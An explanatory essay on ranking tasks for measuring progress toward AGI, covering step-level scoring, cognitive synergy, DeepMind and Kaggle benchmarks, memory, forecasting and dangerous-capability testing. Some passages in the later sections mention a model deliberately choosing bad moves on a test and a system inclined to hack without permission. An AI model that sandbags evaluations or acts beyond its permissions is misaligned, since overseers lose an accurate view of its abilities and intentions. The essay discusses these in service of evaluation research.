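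Scoring each step of a task separately makes it easier to tell systems apart. Suppose a task has five independent steps and succeeds only if all five do. A system that passes each step 50% of the time completes the task in about 3% of attempts, and one that passes each step 60% of the time completes it in about 8%. With 100 attempts each, the difference between 3 and 8 successes could easily be chance, but the 500 step results for each system would show the ten-point difference fairly clearly.

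Besides adding work, splitting a task can remove the hard part. A driver has to notice an unexpected sign while watching the traffic, but a separate test of noticing signs reveals that there may be one to find. Splitting also produces simpler tasks. A neuropsychologist in the 2011 discussion observed that simple tasks help to locate damage in a patient's brain but are also the ones narrow AI is most likely to solve.

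### The cognitive synergy argument

Goertzel had a deeper objection to measuring partial progress. *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?* (Goertzel and Wigmore, 2011) starts from cognitive synergy, the hypothesis that human-level intelligence depends on several components working together. *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* (2017) describes these components as different ways of creating knowledge, each connected with a type of memory, that help one another with searches too large for any one of them. In *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021), synergy means that the processes can help each other when they get stuck.

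Goertzel and Wigmore illustrate the idea with a system that reaches human level with all ten of its components, is badly impaired with eight, and may do hardly anything with six or seven. They then make the stronger assumption of "tricky cognitive synergy", meaning that for any given task, some simple specialised program does better than a system with only six of the components. This is plausible if a component that must work with many others is harder to build than one that works alone, which was Goertzel's experience with his own project, OpenCog.

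If both assumptions hold, any test of partial progress will favour narrow programs over an unfinished AGI. A reader suggested the Hutter Prize, a text-compression contest, as a test that developers could not game. Goertzel replied that small gains would come from adjusting existing compression methods, that dramatic gains would be extremely hard, and that nothing in between might be feasible. He and Wigmore conclude that developers should not worry much about a lack of impressive intermediate results.

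That conclusion is convenient for anyone with no results to show, and a project on the wrong path could use the same excuse. Goertzel and Wigmore acknowledge that they have proved nothing and say they would welcome a good test. Their argument is also weaker against a suite than against a single task, because one system must take every test in the suite, even if a different narrow program may win each one. Russell Wallace made this point in the same discussion when he recommended a compound test of many different tasks. The suite would also need tasks that nobody had prepared for, to rule out the "big switch statement" that Adams and colleagues described.

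### Evidence that would decide between them

Splitting a task into steps assumes that a system that succeeds on the steps will also succeed on the whole task, and a builder can check this by testing both. If a system passes each of five steps 90% of the time, it should complete the whole task in about 59% of attempts. A result near 59% would support giving partial credit for steps. If the result were 20%, either the system would be failing to connect the steps, as expected under the synergy argument, or the separate tests would have made the steps too easy. To find out which, the builder could help the system with one connection at a time, such as by reminding it what the sign said.

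Researchers can also test for synergy by removing a component from a working system. If synergy is strong, performance should fall even on tasks that do not obviously need that component. GPT-6 Astra scored much lower on ARC-AGI-3 when it could not keep its reasoning between moves, which fits a mild version of this prediction. But those games clearly depend on memory, so the result does not show that the loss spreads to tasks that don't. GPT-5 did very well in mathematics without any long-term memory storage, which is evidence against the strict version. Goertzel could reply that such a model is a very broad collection of narrow skills rather than an unfinished AGI.

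A sudden jump in whole-task scores would not settle the question, because it can happen without synergy. When the pass rate on each of five independent steps rises from 50% to 90%, success on the whole task rises from 3% to 59%. Scores on the individual steps before the jump would be more useful evidence. If they improved steadily, a suite that gave credit for each step would have detected the progress. If several general systems showed no advantage on any step until their last component was in place, Goertzel and Wigmore would have a much better case.

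## Rival answers to which tasks come first

People disagree about which tasks should come first because they want to learn different things about partly general systems. Some want to know which human abilities a system lacks. Others want to predict its effect on jobs or find out whether a company can safely release it. Seven answers have serious support, and some organisations back more than one.

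### Abilities that existing tests miss

Google DeepMind would start with the abilities that lack good benchmarks. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* finds useful benchmarks for problem solving, perception and world knowledge, but few for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. The accompanying blog post of the same name adds executive functions to the abilities with few good benchmarks. The case for starting with these abilities is that a builder usually learns most from testing something nobody has measured well. A weakness in one of them could also keep a system from doing real work even as its scores on popular tests rise.

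To get the missing tests, DeepMind held a hackathon with Kaggle from 17 March to 16 April 2026. Entrants designed a test for one of the five abilities and could try it on a range of leading models. The prizes totaled $200,000, with $10,000 for each of the top two entries per ability and $25,000 for each of the four best entries overall.

GAUGE, a test of metacognition, won one of the four grand prizes. According to Eros Innovation's *Eros GenAI Researchers Win Grand Prize in Google DeepMind × Kaggle AGI* (2026), a press release from the winners' employer, GAUGE measures how accurately a model judges its own confidence, whether it behaves differently when it is unsure, and whether the two are connected. The researchers ran it on eight models with questions from mathematics, logic and general knowledge, but the press release gives no scores.

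GAUGE looks at behaviour because a model can state that it is unsure and then act as if it were certain. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, a blog post by another prizewinner, suggests measuring confidence through bets. The model may answer a question or abstain. Suppose it wins *g* dollars for a correct answer, loses *l* dollars for a wrong one, and gets nothing if it abstains. If it thinks its answer is correct with probability *p*, answering is worthwhile only when

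*p* × *g* > (1 − *p*) × *l*, or *p* > *l* / (*g* + *l*).

If a correct answer wins $1 and a wrong answer loses $3, a model should answer only if it is more than 75% confident. The tester can vary the stakes to estimate the confidence the model acts on, then compare it with the confidence it states. The method assumes that the model tries to maximise its average winnings. A risk-averse model would look less confident than it is.

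The same blogger won a prize for executive functions with Turn Bench, two sets of simple turn-based games. In the farm games, the player can gather resources each turn or spend several turns building a farm that produces them, and the goal changes partway through. In the battle games, the player must learn which creatures beat which. Five people tried the games and found the battles trivial, but some leading models struggled. In one farm game, Claude Haiku spent five days on a farm that could no longer be ready in time, and kept building even after writing that this had been a critical mistake.

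*Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026) describes another entry for executive functions, in which models assign employees to shifts. Ordinary optimisation software can find the best possible schedule, so the test can give partial credit on a scale from 0 to 100. The problems range from 105 to 3,360 slots.

| Model | Small | Medium | Large | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 100.0 | 98.9 | 53.8 | 84.2 |
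| GPT-5.4 | 97.7 | 85.4 | 31.2 | 71.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.9 | 73.9 | 39.4 | 71.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.1 | 53.6 | 47.6 | 63.1 |
| Mean of all models tested | 81.5 | 58.3 | 28.6 | |

The top three models score almost the same on small problems but clearly differ on large ones. The ranking also changes with problem size. GPT-5.4 scores 32 points higher than Claude Opus 4.6 on medium problems and 16 points lower on large ones.

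These entries are promising, but it is not yet clear that they measure the abilities they are named after. In one battle game, the model Qwen3-30B found a winning match-up on its third turn, then spent about ten turns retesting worse ones. The blogger attributes the failure partly to poor working memory and partly to inflexibility, so the game does not measure either one separately. Few people could fill 3,360 shifts without software, so a low score on the large problems would not show that a model is worse than a person. DeepMind's own protocol calls for a large, representative human sample, and five players are too few to provide one.

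The blogger thinks a good test should either closely match real use or give stable results when the prompt and context change, and admits that Turn Bench does neither. Executive functions may also be the least neglected of the five abilities, because existing tests of long computer tasks require a lot of planning.

The judging has attracted criticism too. *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*, an opinion piece on nocode.tech, reports that users of the forum Hacker News thought an AI system had written one of the winning entries. The article does not name the entry or give other evidence, so the accusation is weak. Even a well-judged prize would only identify a good design, and somebody would still have to check the items and collect human scores.

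Google has also tried to fill the gap in social cognition with competitive games. Its *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* announces two additions to a platform that began with chess, one for social deduction and one for calculated risk. The tests should saturate slowly because the opponents improve along with the models. But a contest among models ranks them only against one another, so the organisers would also need human players to find out whether the models match people.

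### Memory and continual learning

Hendrycks and colleagues consider long-term memory storage the most serious gap. A system without it is like an employee who starts every day as a new recruit. Continual learning is the broader ability to keep acquiring knowledge and skills after initial training without losing earlier abilities.

Some memory tests only require a system to find a fact again. LongMemEval, from 2024, has 500 questions about long conversation histories between a user and an assistant. Some questions combine facts from several conversations, and others concern facts that have changed. Commercial assistants of the time were about 30% less accurate when they had to remember the information over many sessions. MemoryAgentBench, from 2025, supplies information in instalments and also tests whether a system can learn a new way of classifying text and replace outdated facts. A system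 can do well on many of these tasks with a good search engine for its own notes. Epoch AI's EBR-bench is more demanding because a player has to get better at a board game through practice, and the models tested hardly improved.

A test of memory needs a control, because a system may already know some of the answers. The tester can put the same questions to a fresh copy that never had the lesson and calculate

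retention = (later score − fresh copy's score) / (immediate score − fresh copy's score).

Suppose the fresh copy scores 20%, and the taught system scores 80% straight after the lesson and 50% a week later. The taught system has kept 30 of the 60 points it gained, so its retention is one half. Without the control, the tester would attribute all 50 points to memory, although 20 came from earlier knowledge. The tester should also repeat a test that the system passed before the lesson, since neural networks often lose old skills when they learn new ones.

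The case against starting with memory is mostly practical. A week-long test is expensive, especially if people have to come back for it too, and every system may score near zero. Developers could also add saved notes within months, so the result may depend more on the product's design than on the model. The test would still be valid, because a suite should judge the whole system. But notes probably preserve facts better than skills, so the suite should test how well systems retain both.

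### Tasks that people find easy

ARC Prize would start with tasks that most people can do but a proto-AGI can't. A proto-AGI by definition fails at some such tasks, so they directly mark the difference between it and an AGI. According to *ARC Prize 2025*, people can solve the ARC-AGI-2 tasks without any training, so a system's failure can hardly be due to a lack of specialist knowledge.

DeepMind adopted a version of this approach in November 2026. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, describes a set of 544 simple, everyday prompts that a model should answer correctly every time. Asking each question only once, as is usual, can hide a lot of unreliability. A model that is right 98% of the time, with independent errors, will answer a question correctly ten times in a row only 82% of the time. If it were asked 544 such questions ten times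 each, it would make at least one mistake on about 100 of them.

DeepMind also offered $50,000 in prizes for finding tasks that leading models still fail. This is an efficient way to find weaknesses, but it makes the scores hard to interpret. If a model fails 1% of everyday questions, contestants who try 50,000 of them will find about 500 failures. The model would score zero on a benchmark made of those failures, although an ordinary user would see it succeed 99 times in 100.

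The ARC-AGI series has the same selection problem, and scores on its recent versions rose so fast that a builder who relies on such tasks must keep finding new ones. Failures on these tasks may also be unimportant, since a bank, for example, has little reason to care whether a system can solve a puzzle its staff will never see.

### Long pieces of real work

An employer mainly wants to know whether a system can finish the job. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index therefore test the finished work, and DeepMind accepts that its own approach cannot replace such tests. Its paper *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* calls it "absolutely critical" to test a system on the workflows that are important where it will be used.

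Long projects also distinguish well between current systems. The best automation rate on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixfold in nine months but stayed below 20%, leaving plenty of room to measure further improvement. By contrast, METR has had difficulty measuring time horizons for the strongest models because its suite had too few tasks that they failed.

These scores are less certain to predict economic effects. Brand and Burnham expect them to correlate with usefulness, but they base this on their judgment of the tasks rather than on measurement. Whether a firm uses a system also depends on its price, speed, and who is liable for mistakes. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* gives the example of a system that fixes a bug in one minute, which is much more useful than one that takes six hours, even if both fixes are correct.

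Long projects also take a lot of time to mark. If three evaluators each spent half an hour on each of the 240 projects in the Remote Labor Index, testing one system would take 360 hours. A developer would also learn little from the result about what to fix, because a corrupted file and an ugly design both count as failures but need very different fixes.

### Forecasting

Some researchers are enthusiastic about forecasting tasks because the answers do not exist when the system takes the test. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) call forecasting a "robust and ungameable measure of general intelligence". They work at FutureSearch, which builds AI forecasting tools, so they have a commercial interest in the claim.

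Their main contribution is a way to produce questions in bulk. AI agents read news articles and company analyses, searched the web, and drafted 14,073 questions. Other agents checked whether each question was worthwhile, clear and possible to settle, and 1,499 remained after these checks and the removal of duplicates. All concerned events due between mid-October and the end of December 2025. In January 2026, another group of agents looked up what had happened. A human expert checked 100 of the results and found four errors.

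The study scores forecasts with the Brier score, which is the average of

(*f* − *o*)²,

where *f* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. About 29% of the events happened, so someone who gave every question a probability of 29% would score about 0.207. The last column shows how much each model improved on that.

| Model | Brier score | Improvement on a constant 29% |
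|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.179 | 13% |
| GPT-5 | 0.149 | 28% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.134 | 35% |

The ranking agrees with the models' general strength, as it should if forecasting draws on general ability. But Gemini 3 Pro appeared late in 2025, so it worked from web research that an agent using GPT-5 had collected in October. Its instructions gave a false date. By the time it made its forecasts, some of the events had probably happened, so protection against leaks depended on what its training data contained. Copies of Gemini 3 Pro also judged most of the outcomes, and any mistakes they shared with the forecaster could have improved its score slightly.

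"Ungameable" is too strong, because even though nobody can memorise answers that do not exist yet, developers can still optimise a system for forecasting questions. Bosse and colleagues did so when they divided questions into smaller ones, which improved the Brier score on one group of questions from 0.141 to 0.132. The system got better at forecasting, but that is no reason to expect it to be better at anything else.

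Forecasting also needs a lot of questions. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and one system correctly says 70% while another says 60%. The first will have a better Brier score by only 0.01 on average. On a single question the difference is 0.07 in its favour if the event happens and 0.13 against it if not, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.092. For the average difference to reach two standard errors, the tester needs

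(2 × 0.092 / 0.01)² ≈ 340 questions.

The number is higher if the questions are related. In the FutureSearch set, 121 questions were about diplomacy over the war in Gaza, and one unexpected event could settle many of them at once.

The questions also cover a narrow range of subjects, with most about politics, regulation, economics, courts or international affairs. A system could do very well on them without being able to recognise a face or remember last week's conversation. Forecasting is a good component for an AGI suite because it combines research with judgment and its answers are very hard to leak, but it cannot replace the other tasks.

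### AI research and cyber operations

Other testers would begin with abilities that could change the risks from AI or the speed of its progress. A system that is good at AI research might help build its successors faster. A system that can break into computer networks could do serious harm even if it cannot follow a film. Neither system has to be an AGI, so testers who measured general ability first could discover these abilities too late.

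The leading laboratories follow this order in their safety testing. Their policies describe levels of dangerous ability at which the laboratories should add safeguards, and they test new models against those levels. The UK's AI Security Institute also runs its own tests.

Tests of the ability to do AI research usually consist of engineering problems with measurable results, such as making a program run faster or a small model more accurate. METR's 2024 RE-Bench compared AI agents with human experts on seven such problems. The best agents scored about four times as high as the experts when both had two hours, but only half as high when both had 32 hours. Models have improved greatly since then, but in METR's November 2026 update they still did not design a useful AI evaluation. Choosing a worthwhile research question may therefore be a separate ability that automatically scored tests would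 miss.

Cyber tests are often capture-the-flag games, in which the player exploits a weakness in a program to find a hidden piece of text. Longer tests simulate a company's network, where an attack takes many steps. At the end of 2025 the AI Security Institute reported that models completed about half of its apprentice-level tasks, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024. It had also tested the first model that could do some tasks at the level of an expert with ten years' experience.

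These results can overstate or understate what a model can do. A simulated network may have no staff watching for intruders, which makes it easier to attack than a real one. A model may also do worse than it could because it refuses to help or the tester's instructions are poor. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)* makes the more general point that a score depends on how well the test draws out a model's ability, and that a model might even choose bad moves deliberately. A safety tester needs to know the most a system could do, so it makes sense to remove the safeguards and allow good tools and a generous budget.

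These tests are weak measures of generality, though, because a developer could train a narrow system to find software faults, much as IBM built Deep Blue to play chess. The tests also leave out what a system tends to do, which *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* treats as separate from what it can do. If two systems are equally good at hacking but only one is inclined to do it without permission, that one is more dangerous.

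### Existing text tests

The easiest plan is to begin with existing text benchmarks. A builder can run dozens of them within days and immediately compare a new system with many older ones, though nobody argues that they are the most important tasks. Composites such as Epoch's index already largely do this. The results predict one another well, as Zeng and Papailiopoulos showed when they used five benchmarks to estimate a model's scores on the rest.

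That finding also limits the value of the plan. If five benchmarks predict the others well, a sixth adds little information, and later ones add even less. A test can also cover many subjects while measuring few abilities. Questions on law, medicine and history, for example, may all require only that the system recall facts and choose among written options.

New text tests can avoid some of this. The shift-scheduling benchmark is text-based, costs little and is scored automatically, yet it separated the leading models on an ability that DeepMind considers undertested. A builder with little money could therefore run a handful of old tests to connect the systems, then write inexpensive tests for abilities the old ones miss. But text can't test everything, because a written description already picks out what matters.

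### Whether a famous test speeds up AI development

All seven answers assume that better measurement is good. One reader of Metaculus's 2022 proposal for an event was not sure. The reader worried that people are good at making numbers go up, and that a highly publicised benchmark would lead them to raise the score and so speed up progress in AI capabilities. At least three other people at or associated with Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, shared the worry. All of them had low confidence in this view, and the reader acknowledged that the event could reveal capabilities that would otherwise stay hidden from the public.

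The organisers at Metaculus called the concern important and valid. One of them wrote that they should not proceed until they had carefully considered the consequences, probably with the help of forecasts, and consulted several disinterested parties. The same organiser later wrote up an idea for an event that would be beneficial overall. The organisers promised to examine the problem but did not answer the objection.

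Prizes attract work on the tasks they reward. According to *ARC Prize 2025*, 1,455 teams submitted 15,154 entries to that year's contest, and paper submissions rose from 47 to 90. It is much harder to show that such a contest speeds up AI as a whole, because some of the entrants would have worked on AI anyway, and methods for solving coloured-grid puzzles may have few other uses.

The objection applies more to some tasks than to others. A prize for long-term memory would direct attention to a weakness that may be holding systems back, so it could speed up progress more than another set of history questions. But companies already have strong commercial reasons to give their products a memory, and a prize of a few thousand dollars would add little. Publishing cyber tasks has an additional danger, because an attacker could learn from a detailed task and its solution.

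A builder can reduce the risk and keep the test by offering no prize or leaderboard and giving the tasks only to a few independent testers. The scores can still help policymakers and forecasters, but keeping the tasks private makes the suite harder for outsiders to check.

### One system and four purposes

A hypothetical proto-AGI, P, illustrates how the order of tasks depends on what the tester wants to know. P correctly answers 97% of the questions in existing text tests and 98% of simple everyday questions. It completes 20% of office projects that take a person a week. It can save notes but otherwise keeps nothing between sessions. Nobody has tested its ability to do AI research or break into networks.

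| Purpose | First | Next | Can wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understand how P differs from people | Memory over several weeks | Metacognition, attention and social cognition | More text tests |
| Predict how fast AI will improve | AI research tasks and long projects | Memory | Simple everyday questions |
| Decide whether to use P for bookkeeping | The firm's own bookkeeping | Reliability and awareness of mistakes | Puzzles and forecasting |
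| Decide whether P is safe to release | Cyber operations and AI research | What P tends to do when unsupervised | General knowledge |

A scientist who wants to understand P would start with memory, because it is unclear whether P's notes make up for what it lacks. The test should include a fresh copy as a control and a human group for comparison, even though both add to the cost. The office projects would come later, because P fails four out of five of them and each failure could have several causes. The scientist would learn more from these projects after measuring the separate abilities.

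For someone who predicts AI progress, the best tasks are those on which scores will change. If systems gained one unit a year on the logistic scale of an item response model with a slope of 1, their success rate on week-long projects would rise from 20% to 40% after one year and 65% after two. On the text tests, it would rise from 97% to 99% in the first year, a change that faulty answer keys could easily hide. AI research also belongs near the top, because if P can do it well, progress may be faster than the assumed one unit a year. The forecaster doesn't need a human baseline for every task, as long as the tasks and the harness stay the same from year to year.

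A firm that needs a bookkeeper should run a narrower test, giving P a sample of the firm's own accounts, including the awkward ones, and counting the mistakes. If P is right 98% of the time, it will make about four errors in 200 entries. That may be acceptable if P flags the entries it is most likely to have got wrong. If it flags 13 entries and those include three of the four errors, a clerk can check 13 entries instead of 200, and one error gets through. If P never flags anything, the clerk has to check all 200, and the firm saves much less. A test like GAUGE is therefore more useful to this firm than another measure of accuracy.

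A safety tester has to consider how bad each outcome would be as well as how uncertain it is. Suppose the tester thinks there is a 5% chance that P could carry out a damaging cyberattack unaided, that releasing such a system would cause $100 million of harm, and that a test would detect the ability 80% of the time and lead to safeguards that prevent the harm. The test is worth 0.05 × 0.8 × $100 million, or $4 million, before subtracting the cost of running it. Suppose there is also a 50% chance that P forgets a client's instructions, at a cost of $200,000, and that a memory test is equally likely to detect this and lead to a fix. That test is worth only $80,000, even though the tester is far less sure of its result. Choosing tasks purely by how well they separate systems would put the memory test first.
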